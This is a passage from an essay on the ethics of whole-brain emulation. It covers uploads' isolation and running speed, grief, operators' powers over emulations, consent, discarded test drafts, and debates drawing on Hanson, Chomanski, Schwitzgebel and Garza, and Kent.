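The economist Eli Dourado is more pessimistic in *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*. He argues that humans evolved for life in the Palaeolithic and are already poorly adapted to eating grain and sweets and sitting at desks all day, and that living without a body would be worse still. The evolutionary mismatch is real, but most office workers don't go mad. An upload also need not be disembodied. If engineers can provide a convincing body and world, he could live more like a forager than an office worker, if he wanted.

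### Having nobody to talk to

Good scenery won't replace company, which costs the operator much more to provide. If an upload wants to talk to another emulated person, the operator must run a second brain, which roughly doubles the computing bill. A biological visitor using a virtual reality headset would cost less, but wouldn't always be available because they have to sleep and work. A language model could talk at any hour, though the upload may not accept it as a friend.

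The nearest evidence about long isolation comes from prisons. Kaba and colleagues (2014) examined 244,699 stays in New York City jails over three years. The 7.3 per cent of stays that included solitary confinement accounted for 53.3 per cent of the acts of self-harm. The link remained after they adjusted for factors such as age and serious mental illness. Some prisoners may have hurt themselves to get out of solitary confinement, so the figures don't show how much of the self-harm came from loneliness.

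In Colorado, however, O'Keefe and colleagues followed 247 male prisoners for a year and found that those in solitary confinement did not generally get worse compared with other prisoners. Critics object that some men in the comparison groups also spent time in isolation. The results suggest that people respond differently to isolation, but it would be reckless to design an upload's life on the assumption that he will be one of those who cope.

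Prisoners also lose their freedom and often live in noisy, frightening places, so an isolated upload might suffer less than they do. But he might suffer more, because he could go without any contact at all, while a prisoner at least sees the guard who brings his food. And if his virtual body can't be injured, his distress wouldn't show up as the self-harm that alerts prison doctors.

### One hour, 42 days

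Speed can turn a short delay into long isolation. Suppose the man runs at 1,000 times human speed and sends his wife a message. She is making dinner and replies after an hour. In that time he experiences:

1,000 × 1 hour = 1,000 hours

1,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 41.7 days

He has waited about 42 days for her message that she would like to talk after dinner. If they then tried to talk aloud, a sentence that took her three seconds would last 50 minutes for him. The United Nations' standards for the treatment of prisoners prohibit solitary confinement for more than 15 days in a row. An operator who left him alone during a lunch break could exceed that limit, because 15 days pass for him in under 22 minutes.

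| Running speed | One real hour feels like | One real year feels like |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of human speed | 6 minutes | 5 weeks |
| Human speed | 1 hour | 1 year |
| 5 times | 5 hours | 5 years |
| 1,000 times | 42 days | 1,000 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 114 years | 1,000,000 years |

The last two speeds far exceed the limit of about five times human speed suggested by the 2026 assessment described earlier. But Ars Technica mentions that emulations might run a million times faster than people, and Linssen and Koene argue that an operator with enough computing power could choose almost any speed.

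A fast upload would also struggle with a robot body. A tenth-of-a-second delay between deciding to move an arm and feeling it move would seem to last 100 seconds. He would need a virtual body running at his own speed, which would cut him off further from the physical world.

An emulated man who runs slowly would miss much of his family's lives. At one tenth of human speed, an hour his wife spent in the kitchen would feel like six minutes to him, and a ten-year-old grandchild would be 30 by the time he had lived two more years. Sandberg and Bostrom think early emulations may run slowly if computing power is scarce.

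In a talk reported by io9, Sandberg asks whether emulations should have the right to live in real time so that they can take part in the rest of society. That would help the man and his wife. It might not suit someone whose friends are all fast uploads, because at human speed that person would miss most of what the friends said. A right to change speed would cover both cases. The man could also pause while waiting for an answer, though he would miss whatever else happened in the meantime.

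Running fast doesn't have to be unpleasant. With friends, books and interesting work, he might enjoy his 42 days. But speed makes the effects of every mistake last longer for him. If a fault leaves him terrified and a technician takes ten minutes to respond, he will be terrified for almost a week. At that speed, the system has to pause him automatically, without waiting for a person to check the alarm.

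### Grief, copies and the fear of death

An upload may wake to grief. If a man's brain spends a century in storage, he could lose his wife, his children and everyone else he knew in what feels like one night. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Lundorff and colleagues estimated that about one in ten adults bereaved by a natural death develops prolonged grief, a severe form that does not ease with time. After an ordinary bereavement, the survivor usually still has a home and other relatives, so the rate among such uploads could be much higher.

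If the original survives, the upload might grieve for people who are still alive. He remembers marrying his wife, but she lives with the original and may not want a relationship with the upload too. His situation is perhaps most like a painful divorce, except that another version of him is still married to her. Even if the original has died, the upload may be distressed to learn that he is a copy.

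Engineers would do better to tell an emulated man the truth than to hide it. If they made the virtual world look like his old house and said nothing, he might find out later and stop trusting them. They could ask him before the scan how he wanted to be told that he had been copied, and have someone he knew there when he woke. This can't help if he changes his mind about copying once it has happened.

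Linssen and Lemmens argue that uploading would not remove the fear of death. They distinguish an upload's body from its substrate, the hardware that runs the brain model. A biological body lets a person act and also keeps their brain alive. An upload can lose its virtual or robot body without dying, because the computer may be somewhere else. It dies only if the data describing its mind are permanently lost.

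Backups make such a death less likely. If a fire destroys the man's computer, the operator can restart him from last month's copy, and he loses a month. But no system can reduce the risk to zero, and Linssen and Lemmens doubt that the fear would shrink in proportion to the risk. They quote the anthropologist Ernest Becker, who thought an accident that took 900 years from a person would be ten times as absurd as one that took 90. They also compare the upload's fear with people's fear of terrorism, which is much greater than the danger to any one person justifies. An upload would also know that its life depended on machines it might not control.

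The second source of anxiety they describe is the body. They argue that even a virtual body has to experience the world from a particular place and can act on it only in certain ways, so people may find it confining. A clumsy or restricted body could produce a kind of claustrophobia. The upload would notice these restrictions every day, but might go years without thinking about its hardware. They also think some people would find it comforting to keep a familiar, self-contained body.

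A bad body would quite plausibly frustrate an emulation. The claim that it would also remind the emulation of death is weaker, since someone can hate a cramped room without being reminded that they will die. One example comes from a virtual reality study in which participants heard that a university would preserve avatars of them for generations. When they learned that nobody would save the avatars, they became so angry that the researchers stopped the study. They may have wanted a lasting legacy, but they may also have been angry about being deceived.

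### Designing for a life worth living

These causes of suffering mean that engineers should have certain things ready before they switch on a human upload. Some of these must fit the individual, because a copied brain keeps its owner's habits, body image and attachments.

| Requirement | Harm it would prevent | Must it fit the individual? |
|---|---|---|
| A distress signal that works even if the virtual body doesn't | Hidden suffering | Yes, if a disability affects how the person communicates |
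| Automatic pausing when brain activity becomes abnormal | Seizures and unknown disorders | Partly, because normal activity varies |
| Carefully checked mood chemistry | Depression, anxiety or mania | Yes, especially after a history of mental illness |
| Comfortable signals for breathing, hunger and tiredness | Breathlessness and a body that feels wrong | Mostly no, apart from fine-tuning |
| A body that responds without noticeable delay | Paralysis, clumsiness and perhaps phantom pain | Yes, in its shape, its spinal cord and any prior disability |
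| Pain relief that leaves signs of distress intact | Avoidable pain | The method no, the amount yes |
| Rich and changing surroundings | Boredom and sensory deprivation | By species first, then by personal taste |
| Company at the same speed | Loneliness | Yes, if the person misses someone in particular |
| A choice of speed, including pauses | Long waits and missed years | Yes, because it depends on whom they want to keep up with |
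| An honest explanation and help with grief | Shock at being a copy or losing everyone | Yes |

The body that suits an emulated person may differ from their old one. A woman who has been blind from birth might find sudden sight bewildering, because her brain has never learned to use it. A man who lost a leg last year may badly want it back, while someone born without one may not want one. Sandberg told Gizmodo that adding an extra pair of arms would be "a kind of inverse phantom limb problem" and would take plenty of practice. Engineers could start with the body the person's brain is used to and let the person try changes later.

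A generic emulation would have no spouse to miss and no old body to compare with its new one, but it would still need company and a body that matched the one its brain had learned to control. If the engineers had combined data from several people, there might be no real body that matched exactly.

The engineers should build the distress signal and the automatic pause first. The man can then tell them that his hands feel too large or that the silence frightens him, and they can stop the emulation while they work out what to change.

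## What could those who control an emulation do to it?

An engineer who can pause the dying man to repair his virtual hands can also pause him for complaining too much. Everyone around him has wished him well so far, but his operator, the person or company that controls his hardware and software, might not.

Some biological adults, such as patients on ventilators and prisoners, also depend heavily on others. But an operator would have powers over an upload that a guard doesn't have over a prisoner, such as restoring it to an earlier state, and could usually use them without the upload finding out.

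| What the operator does | What happens to him | Would he notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses him | He misses whatever happens meanwhile | Only if he can check the date |
| Rewinds him to an earlier save | He loses every memory since then | Only if somebody tells him |
| Copies him | Another person now has all his memories | No |
| Edits him | His moods, beliefs or loyalties change | Perhaps not, since the edit could also remove his suspicions |
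| Reads his brain activity | Someone may learn what he is thinking | No |
| Deletes him | He stops existing | No |

His wife might notice that he had forgotten last week's conversation. But her messages reach him through the operator's computers, so the operator could block them or forge others. As io9 points out, the law might also treat a human emulation as a non-entity.

### Does he owe the operator his life?

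In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) reject an argument an operator might make, that it may switch the man off whenever it likes because he would be dead without the operator. They imagine someone who builds a robot with a humanlike mind for $1,000 and pays $10 a month to maintain it. Two years later, he wants to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead, and tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had.

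Schwitzgebel and Garza compare him to a couple, Ana and Vijay, who have a son on the understanding that they can stop paying for him whenever they choose. The boy lives happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday they decide they would rather have a boat, and kill him painlessly. He would never have existed without the arrangement, but that does not excuse killing him. Schwitzgebel and Garza also think that owning such a robot does not give anyone the right to mistreat it, just as legal ownership did not justify slavery.

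In their view, creators owe such a being more than they owe a human stranger, because they chose to bring it into existence and shaped what it is like. They consider the duties of employers, parents and gods as models. An employer's duties are usually too weak, and a parent's are closer, although an upload of a 74-year-old has adult judgement from the first day. A god's duties suit an operator who controls somebody's entire world, who would therefore have a duty to prevent needless suffering in it.

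Unlike a child, who eventually grows up, an upload might need electricity for thousands of years. Schwitzgebel and Garza would allow a creator to send the being into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life instead of supporting it forever. For an upload, that means being able to pay for its own computing and to leave a bad operator.

### Balthasar and the genie

The philosopher Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, asks whether it is acceptable to put anyone in such a position. He starts from a definition by Nicholas Vrousalis, on which B is vulnerable to A if three things are true:

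1. B lacks something that B needs in order to flourish.
2. B can get it only from A.
3. A is free to withhold it.

Chomanski treats this as the extreme case and allows for degrees of vulnerability. B is less vulnerable if the thing matters less to B, if more independent suppliers offer it, or if rules limit A's freedom to withhold it. An upload that needs computing to stay alive, has a single operator and has no legal rights is close to the extreme on all three counts. Chomanski compares it to a very small child, except that it may never outgrow its dependence.

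One objection is that adults make themselves vulnerable all the time, by falling in love or boarding a plane. Chomanski answers that they choose to do so, and that people seldom need their friends in order to stay alive. An emulation can't agree to anything before it exists. (The dying man could agree before his scan, but that helps only if the upload is him.)

To find out when imposing this vulnerability is wrong, Chomanski imagines that a genie visits a man called Balthasar. The genie offers to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with a good chance of a decent life. But the child will always carry a hidden device that lets Balthasar kill it or change its personality, mood or intelligence by pressing a button.

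If everybody in Balthasar's world always does what justice requires, it is permissible for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar to accept it, because he will never misuse the device. If people there are thoroughly selfish and often enjoy hurting others, both the offer and the acceptance are wrong, and inspectors wouldn't help because they would be just as cruel. Chomanski concludes that what matters is how we can expect people to use such power.

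Real people are mostly self-interested, and so are the officials who would regulate them. Chomanski considers licensing the creators of emulations, monitoring them and punishing abusers, but he has little faith in central authorities. Interest groups could capture the licensing body. He cites studies that found no effect of child-protection investigations on children's well-being, and says there is little solid evidence that ethics committees protect research subjects. He also doubts that voters would pay enough attention to hold officials accountable.

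He prefers competition among those who would protect emulations. Emulations that earned money could hire protection agencies and switch if one served them badly. The agencies would have a reason to look for mistreated emulations, since each would be a potential customer. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so governments would compete to protect them in return for taxes.

Chomanski admits that this is only a sketch, and claims only that competing institutions look more promising than a single central one. Even this comparison is uneven, because he judges central institutions by their record, while protection agencies for emulations have none. It is also hard to measure how well ethics committees work, but that doesn't show that they fail.

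### Could he leave?

Competition protects a customer only if the customer can leave. To switch agencies, the man would have to know that something was wrong, reach another agency, pay it and have his data moved. His operator could interfere at every step, and could even invent an agency that told him everything was fine.

An upload could find it difficult to change operators even if the current one is honest. Linssen and Koene expect that an upload could usually move between operators whose models have comparable designs. But a model built around one company's specialised chips might not run anywhere else, which they call "operator lock-in". They also warn that an operator could become a monopoly. An upload who believes that only a machine with a physical part for each neuron can feel anything could have even fewer options, because they wouldn't regard a move to an ordinary server as an escape.

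Moving an emulated man to a new operator also means copying him. If the old operator secretly keeps its copy, that copy has the same memories as the man who reached safety but no one to protect him.

Chomanski adds in a footnote that governments might attract research on emulations by narrowing what counts as abuse, a problem he isn't sure how to solve. Competition gives governments a reason to treat emulations well if the emulations choose where they run, but a reason to be lenient with operators if the operators choose. An operator always makes the first choice, because the emulation doesn't exist yet.

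Chomanski's plan would work best for a rich person who hired an agency before being scanned, and worst for a worker whose employer copied them in a country with weak laws. It also needs some central enforcement, by an authority strong enough to make operators release people who want to leave.

Emulated animals couldn't hire anyone to help them, and Chomanski fears that the law might not protect them either, just as the US Animal Welfare Act doesn't cover laboratory mice. He suggests letting people sue on an emulated animal's behalf and keep part of the damages. Potential plaintiffs would then have a reason to hope for abuse, but the operators' insurers would have a reason to prevent it.

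### The Age of Em

Chomanski assumes that emulations could earn enough to buy protection. The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives reasons to doubt this. It applies standard economics to a world where emulations, or "ems", are cheap to make and markets are competitive and lightly regulated.

Suppose running an emulated surgeon costs $10 an hour and hospitals pay $100 an hour for her work. Whoever is allowed to copy her can make a profit of $90 an hour by running another copy. More copies bring the price down, and copying stops only when the price is barely above $10. Human surgeons can stay scarce because each takes years to train, but a trained emulation can be copied as easily as any other file. The surgeon could refuse to be copied for such low pay, but if one equally good surgeon accepted it, copies of that surgeon could fill every vacancy.

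Hanson estimates that once 1,000 people have been scanned and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. Wages would also become more equal, because the most skilled emulations would be as plentiful as any others. Econlib quotes his prediction that employers would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than now.

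Employers would copy only the most productive people. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 humans, as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists. These copies would tend to be clever, conscientious and agreeable, and might work 12 hours a day. Most would have 50 or more years of experience, which is when he expects their productivity to peak.

Most of their work would fall to "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by its close. Many would do a single task lasting about an hour. Spurs are cheap because nobody pays to run them while they rest. An em that works 12 hours a day must run for two hours for every hour it works, but a spur that only works needs just one. Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or three. But a spur's experience disappears with it, so nobody learns from the task.

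Hanson thinks ems would see the end of a spur as forgetting an afternoon, not as a death. Parfit's view supports this, since the em who continues has nearly all the same memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza similarly suggest that if someone splits into five, killing one of the five ten minutes later seems less tragic than killing a unique person. But if a spur decides at the end of the afternoon that it wants to go on living, it is hard to see why its agreement that morning to be ended should settle the matter.

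### Would such lives be worth living?

The ems Hanson describes are poor, but they don't have to suffer hunger, illness, pain or dirt, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds. He argues that productive people tend to be happier, and expects that ems will usually have a right to suicide. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said he was describing a likely scenario rather than advocating it.

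He accepts that slavery is possible but says low wages would remove most of the profit from owning an em. This is only partly reassuring, because ten cents an hour from each of a million copies is $100,000 an hour, and an owner who enjoys cruelty would have a reason to own ems even without a profit.

Hanson also points out that nearly all humans earned close to subsistence until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion still do. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) says such reassurances backfire. Contrary to Hanson, he also thinks that employers who can copy anyone will choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Hanson's chapters on love and religion would then describe roughly the opposite of what would happen.

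If Caplan is right, the ems might be perfectly content. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza warn against creating humanlike minds that want to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their makers. Employers who could choose among billions of people might find such a mind without designing it. Its contentment would be evidence that it enjoyed its life, but not that anyone had given it a real choice.

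How poor the ems are matters too. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Bayesian Investor asks whether wages would be 50 per cent or 1 per cent above subsistence, and thinks Hanson hints at the former. If an em costs $10 an hour to run, or $240 a day, the higher wage leaves it $120 a day for savings, friends or a protection agency, and the lower wage leaves $2.40.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the emulation roadmap, raises a deeper worry. Art, play and friendship take time and computing power. If emulations with no interest in these things can do the same work more cheaply, competition will favour them. Companies might then strip minds down further, keeping only the parts a job requires and linking them to software, until an immensely rich civilisation had no conscious beings left to enjoy its wealth.

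Hanson agrees that ems might have less interest in art, sex or parenting, but thinks minds are too complicated for engineers to remove major human capacities. So the disagreement is mostly about how much engineers could remove from a mind without ruining its ability to work, and nobody has an emulation to test this on. Hanson's reply also offers little reassurance about the long run, because he expects the age of em to last only a year or two and doesn't claim to know what follows.

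His economy may never exist, because he assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. If the 2026 assessment described earlier is right, AGI will come first. The argument about human workers in Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) would then also apply to ems. An em whose work is worth less than its electricity would have to live on savings or charity, and would depend even more on its operator.

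### Theft and ransom

Even a kind operator might fail to keep other people out. Hanson expects most ems to fear "mind-theft", in which somebody steals a copy to enslave it, torture it or learn its secrets. An em would have no way of knowing it had been copied, because the original stays in place. Backups make theft more likely, because each one is another copy to steal.

The danger depends on whether computers can be made secure. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that publishing emulation software openly would make the technology safer if computers can be made secure, but might make it more dangerous if serious flaws are unavoidable.

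Linssen and Koene imagine a virus that gets into an operator's system and tortures an emulation until somebody pays a ransom. The operator could pause every emulation while it removed the virus, but it could do nothing about a stolen copy running on the thief's own computer. A woman might be talking to her emulated husband, who is safe and well, when a message arrives saying that another copy of him is in agony. If the copy ran at 1,000 times human speed, it would experience about 42 days of torture during an hour spent deciding whether to pay. Paying might not help, because the thief could keep a second copy and demand another ransom.

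### Reading his thoughts

Linssen and Koene note that an operator could record the activity of an emulation's whole brain and analyse it with decoding software. If the emulation used a robot body, someone might also intercept the wireless link. Even an operator that couldn't decode the recordings could copy the emulation, question the copy, delete it and try again with a different approach.

Suppose each attempt has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting him to reveal a password, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

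1 − 0.999ⁿ

This probability is 63 per cent after 1,000 attempts and more than 99.99 per cent after 10,000. The man who continued would remember none of the interrogations, but up to 10,000 copies of him would have gone through one.

### What might protect him?

Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, suggested in 2014 that emulated people should own their hardware or have legal protection for it, since it is in a sense their body. Linssen and Koene make a similar proposal. Ownership would stop an operator from deleting the man because it wanted his chips for someone else. But if he ran on 20,000 chips, as the 2026 assessment suggests, he would need a great deal of money to own them. The law would also have to stop lenders from seizing the hardware if he fell into debt. And he would still have to trust the technicians who maintained it.

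*Secure homes for digital people* proposes defending an emulated person with software that would combine him with a virtual home he controls, then scramble the two together so that others could run the program but not read or alter it. He would decide what to see and hear, and could pause himself for as long as he liked. With current methods, the scrambling might make him 10 billion times slower, so one second of thought would take more than 300 years. The essay suggests that more efficient encryption might eventually reduce the slowdown to a factor of two, but that a factor of 10,000 is also plausible.

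Scrambling alone wouldn't stop anyone from saving the man and restarting him repeatedly. The essay's remedy is a small tamper-resistant device that numbers and signs everything sent to him. If he has reached message 900 and a thief restores him to message 500, he will accept only a signed message 501, and the device will never issue a second message 501. This works only if the device's maker is honest and nobody has kept the original scan, from which a thief could build an unprotected copy. The defence would also keep out the engineers who need to monitor him for seizures.

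A law requiring a minimum level of fidelity wouldn't be enough to protect emulations, because an accurate copy can still have a cruel operator. Some operators might also move to countries without such a law to avoid the cost of complying.

A right to move would require operators to export each emulation in a form that others could run, and to delete their own copies afterwards. Exporting is easy to check, but it is very hard to prove that no copy remains.

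The same difficulty affects a right to stop. Linssen and Koene say that a suffering upload could ask its operator to end the emulation and destroy the backups, but that operators would have different moral views and the law might limit what they could do. If a fault in the model caused the request, deleting the upload at once would be a terrible mistake. The operator could instead pause the upload while other people looked for a fault, but an operator that had paid a great deal for the upload's skills would have a reason to prolong the search.

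Outside inspectors could check on emulations that cannot complain. *The Interests of Digital Minds* notes that every British laboratory licensed for animal experiments has its own welfare and ethics review body, and similar bodies could cover emulated mice. Finding secret laboratories would be harder, though Chomanski suggests looking for unusual energy use.

Inspection conflicts with mental privacy because the best evidence of abuse may be in the man's memories. Hanson describes police spurs, short-lived copies that search private information and report only violations of the law. An inspector's spur could search the man's memories in the same way and then end, so that nothing else it learned would be kept. The man would have to trust that nobody had copied the spur before it ended.

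### What the law says now

By contrast, Idaho and Utah have recent laws that prevent artificial intelligence from becoming a legal person, according to a discussion of *The stakes of AI moral status*. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient. Such measures would apply to an upload only if a court considered a copied human mind to be artificial intelligence.

UNESCO's member states called for the protection of mental privacy in a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, adopted in November 2025. The recommendation mainly covers devices that measure or alter a nervous system. An upload's operator would not need such a device, because the emulated brain activity would already be on the operator's computers.

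If a court decided that the man was an artificial intelligence, he might be unable to own his hardware, hire a protection agency or sue his operator. His wife could own the hardware for him, but then she would be his operator.

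## Is it permissible to create an emulation, and who can consent?

Somebody has to decide to run the dying man as an upload before he can have an operator. He can consent to having his brain scanned, much as he might consent to surgery, but the upload will live with the result, and it can't consent to anything until it is running.

### Can he sign for the upload?

The simplest reason to accept a person's consent to being uploaded is that he is consenting for himself. If he survives as the upload, he is like a patient who agrees to surgery and then lives with the consequences. The upload will remember signing the consent form and why he signed it.

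Treating a person's consent as valid for his upload relies on a theory of identity that many philosophers reject. If the upload is somebody else, he has no more right to volunteer it for a hard life than to volunteer his brother. He may consent more readily the surer he is that the upload won't be him, since he expects to feel none of the hardship, but that same certainty weakens his authority to consent for it.

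Even if the upload is the same person as the volunteer, consenting once can't settle everything. People who volunteer for medical research can usually withdraw. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) ask whether a person could still retract their data once the emulation is functioning as a separate individual. Retracting it before the first run would mean deleting a file, but doing so afterwards would end someone who may want to continue, so by then only the upload should be able to withdraw. Feygin and colleagues also admit that nobody could give volunteers a complete list of the risks.

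An advance directive may be a better model than a surgical consent form. It sets out how doctors should treat a patient who has become unable to decide, and it stops applying if the patient recovers that ability. Likewise, the man's consent would let engineers switch on the upload and look after it while it was confused, but the upload would then make its own decisions. Directives also generally carry more weight when they refuse treatment than when they demand it. The engineers should respect a written request never to wake up paralysed, but they should ignore an instruction to keep the upload running even if it objected.

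But a directive is for a patient who already exists and needs somebody to make a decision. Nobody has to create an upload, which makes the choice more like having a child. No child agrees to be born, and few people think this makes having children wrong, so lack of consent alone can't make creating an emulation wrong.

A company can still wrong an emulation in ways that parents usually don't wrong a child. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. It creates her because she will be useful, and has no plans to love her. It can foresee that its tests will harm her and mostly benefit other people. The company also can't say, as parents can about raising a child, that raising Emma is part of what makes their lives worthwhile.

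These differences depend on who creates the emulation and why. Children who pay for their father's upload because they love him are more like parents, while an employer who wants a surgeon's skill is more like Emma's makers.

*Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* proposes that creators of new minds should make fair provision for them. It also proposes that creators have some reason to choose, from all the beings they could create, the one with the best expected life. This second principle fits uploading badly, because a dying man who wants to be uploaded does not benefit if a cheerful thirty-year-old stranger is uploaded instead, even if the stranger might have a better life as an upload.

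### Edits, painful experiments and dementia

The directive model gives different answers for different decisions.

| Decision | Can the original make it in advance? | What can the upload do once it is able to decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Treat his depression | Yes, as he could for himself | Ask the engineers to reverse the change |
| Make him less shy | He can ask, but it is better to wait | Choose for himself |
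| Make him loyal to his operator | No | Very little, because the edit may stop him from objecting |
| Use him in painful experiments | No | Volunteer, and stop whenever he likes |

Bradley and Saad note that engineers could shape Emma until she consented to constant monitoring, but they object that such consent would rest on earlier deception and brainwashing. Treating an upload's depression is different because he asked for it before anyone had changed him, though it seems to raise a similar worry, since he may be grateful partly because the treatment lifted his mood. An edit is easiest to defend when the upload wants it beforehand and is still glad of it afterwards.

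Painful experiments are a clearer case. A living volunteer has the right to withdraw. If the man signed away that right for his upload, he would be doing something an ethics committee wouldn't let him do for himself.

Dementia makes it unclear whose wishes should count even before the scan. Suppose a man writes at 69 that he wants to be uploaded, but at 74, with Alzheimer's, says no whenever anyone mentions it. If the engineers wait until he dies naturally, the scan is a little like organ donation, and what he wrote at 69 is a reasonable guide. But they may want to preserve his brain while he is alive, before the disease destroys more of it. That would kill him while he was refusing, and a five-year-old document shouldn't be enough to permit it, even if waiting means the upload loses some memories.

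The engineers' choice of target also affects whose opinion they will hear later. An upload restored to how he was at 69 will probably approve of the restoration, while one that keeps the damage may be as content as he was at 74 and see nothing to fix.

### 1,220 drafts

Relying on consent is hardest to justify for versions that nobody means to keep. Koene counts discarding imperfect emulations among the field's ethical problems, and a project could easily produce many of them, for example if engineers needed a hypothetical three rounds of testing to get an upload they were happy with.

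| Purpose of the runs | Number of drafts | Length of each run | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking basic activity | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 7 days |
| Testing memories and skills | 200 | 1 day | 200 days |
| Checking that it learns normally | 20 | 30 days | 600 days |
| All runs | 1,220 | | 807 days |

That is about 2.2 years of possible experience, measured in the drafts' own time. The engineers should shorten the longer runs if suffering is the main concern, because the 10-minute runs account for less than 1 per cent of the time. If the main concern is ending a life, they should do fewer short runs, which produce 82 per cent of the discarded drafts.

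Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that drafts like these can feel anything. The project would then cause an average of about 81 days of experience in minds that would be thrown away. This average is misleading because the drafts have nearly the same design, so probably either most of them can feel or none can. The most likely outcome is no harm, but there is a smaller chance of up to two years of confusion, pain or terror.

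Emma's case is far worse. She spends the equivalent of several million years of processing in a state like dreaming or psychosis before her mind half works, and another million or so before she thinks coherently. The company then spends about 10 million subjective years testing and adjusting her goals, and 10 billion more testing copies of her in groups. Bradley and Saad don't offer this as a forecast, and a copy of one working brain might need less correction than an average of thousands. They argue that the company can't excuse deleting the early Emmas as self-defence, because those versions were too confused to threaten anybody.

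Creating a mind with impairments isn't always wrong. Parents sometimes knowingly have a child who will be disabled, and the child's life can be good. The drafts' position is so bad because the engineers plan to delete them.

Engineers could reduce the harm by keeping the first full runs in deep sleep, when people seem to feel little or nothing, but they would still have to wake a draft emulation to test its memories. They could also repair one draft repeatedly, as surgeons might operate several times on the same patient, instead of deleting it and starting again. Bradley and Saad allow that a person may survive having some memories erased, whereas deleting the whole draft leaves nothing of them.

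The man might set his own limits, such as a maximum number of waking runs and a pause at the first sign of distress. If the drafts are different people, he can't consent for them. But he can refuse to let anyone use his brain data to make them, and engineers should respect his refusal.

### Is deleting a copy killing someone?

Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad for several connected reasons. It may involve suffering, and it always irreversibly stops a person's experience and identity. With emulations, some of these can happen without the others. Pausing an emulation stops its experience, but the pause can be reversed. If an emulation is restored from last month's backup after an accident, its death is only what Sandberg calls partial.

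This is reassuring if the restored emulation is the same person. McKenzie and colleagues note that some supporters of emulation think each branch becomes a distinct person as soon as it splits off, so ending it is death. On that view, the man who lived through the last month has died and been replaced by someone very like him.

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that deleting an emulation may differ morally from killing a biological person, even if nobody ever learns whether emulations are conscious. The idea depends on the speculation that a brain's behaviour depends on unknown quantum states, which quantum mechanics forbids copying. Nobody could then fully predict or duplicate a brain, whereas an emulation can be copied exactly. If this is right, it helps to explain why losing one of ten backups might not matter much. But it gives no reason to discount an emulation's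 suffering before deletion, or the loss of an emulation that has no backup.

Keeping emulations also causes problems. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes Sandberg's worry about emulations that develop incurable disorders. If we may not switch off a biological patient in the same condition, he writes, we may not switch off the emulation either. We could end up with many emulated "patients" who need a lot of resources, teach researchers nothing and have no realistic chance of a cure.

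One partial solution is to pause the patients, since storing them takes disk space but no processors. Engineers could restart them if someone found a treatment.

But a pause that never ends has the same effect on the patient as deletion, and it may be easier on the operator's conscience. Many people with schizophrenia or other lasting illnesses want to go on living, and an emulated patient who can say so should be able to stay running. For one who can't, the operator could at least set a date for outside doctors to review the case. BioEdge also asks whether stored emulations might have a right to be run from time to time. That would make sense for someone who enjoyed being awake, but it would be cruel to wake a patient every year only to tell them there was still no cure.

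### Do a thousand identical lives count a thousand times?

If ending one of many copies is less serious, perhaps creating another copy also does less good. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, tests this idea with a thought experiment. Alice is 21 and dying of a disease that has spared her brain. Programmers can run either N emulations of Alice or one emulation each of N different people, all equally admirable and in the same position. Each emulation would live in its own sealed virtual world. The same random events would occur in every world, so every Alice would have exactly the same life. Nobody outside would ever see or hear from any of the emulations.

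If one such life has value V, there are three possible answers:

- Values add up, so the Alices are worth NV, the same as N different people.
- Repeating her life adds nothing, so they are worth V. Kent calls this replication futility.
- Repeating it adds something, but less than a new person's life would. Kent calls this replication inferiority.

On the first answer, programmers should choose the Alices, because one scan is cheaper than N scans. Kent finds this hard to accept. He would be glad of an extra year as an emulation, but would feel little gratitude for a promise to replay exactly the same year elsewhere. Giving Alice every life and the others none also seems unfair. Under replication inferiority, if each replay were worth 90 per cent of the one before, a million Alices would be worth less than 10V, compared with 1,000,000V for a million different people.

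Functionalism, the view that experience depends only on how a system processes information, may imply replication futility, meaning that N computers doing the same processing would produce only one set of experiences between them. Kent doesn't claim to know whether this is true. He adds that tiny differences in the processing shouldn't change the answer much, since a life is worth about the same if one pixel of what a person sees is briefly the wrong shade.

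Kent discusses futility for lives worth living. If it also applied to suffering, running the same painful experiment on an emulated mouse 50,000 times would be no worse than running it once. A functionalist who thought all the runs shared one experience might have to accept this. Anyone who thinks the runs are separate experiences can say that pain is bad each time, even if repeating a happy life adds little.

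None of this justifies creating the 1,220 drafts, because they would not be identical. One might have amnesia and another seizures. Kent also warns against using similarity to decide that some groups of living people matter less. He thinks a sensible measure would count any two humans alive today as too different for similarity to reduce how much they matter.

### Ban it, delay it or regulate it?

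In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) proposes a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Mapping brains would presumably stay legal, but running an emulation of a whole mouse brain might not. He argues that we should never risk a large, irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. Artificial consciousness carries such a risk, and nobody can calculate its size without a good theory of consciousness or suffering. Research could lead governments to lift the ban early or extend it.

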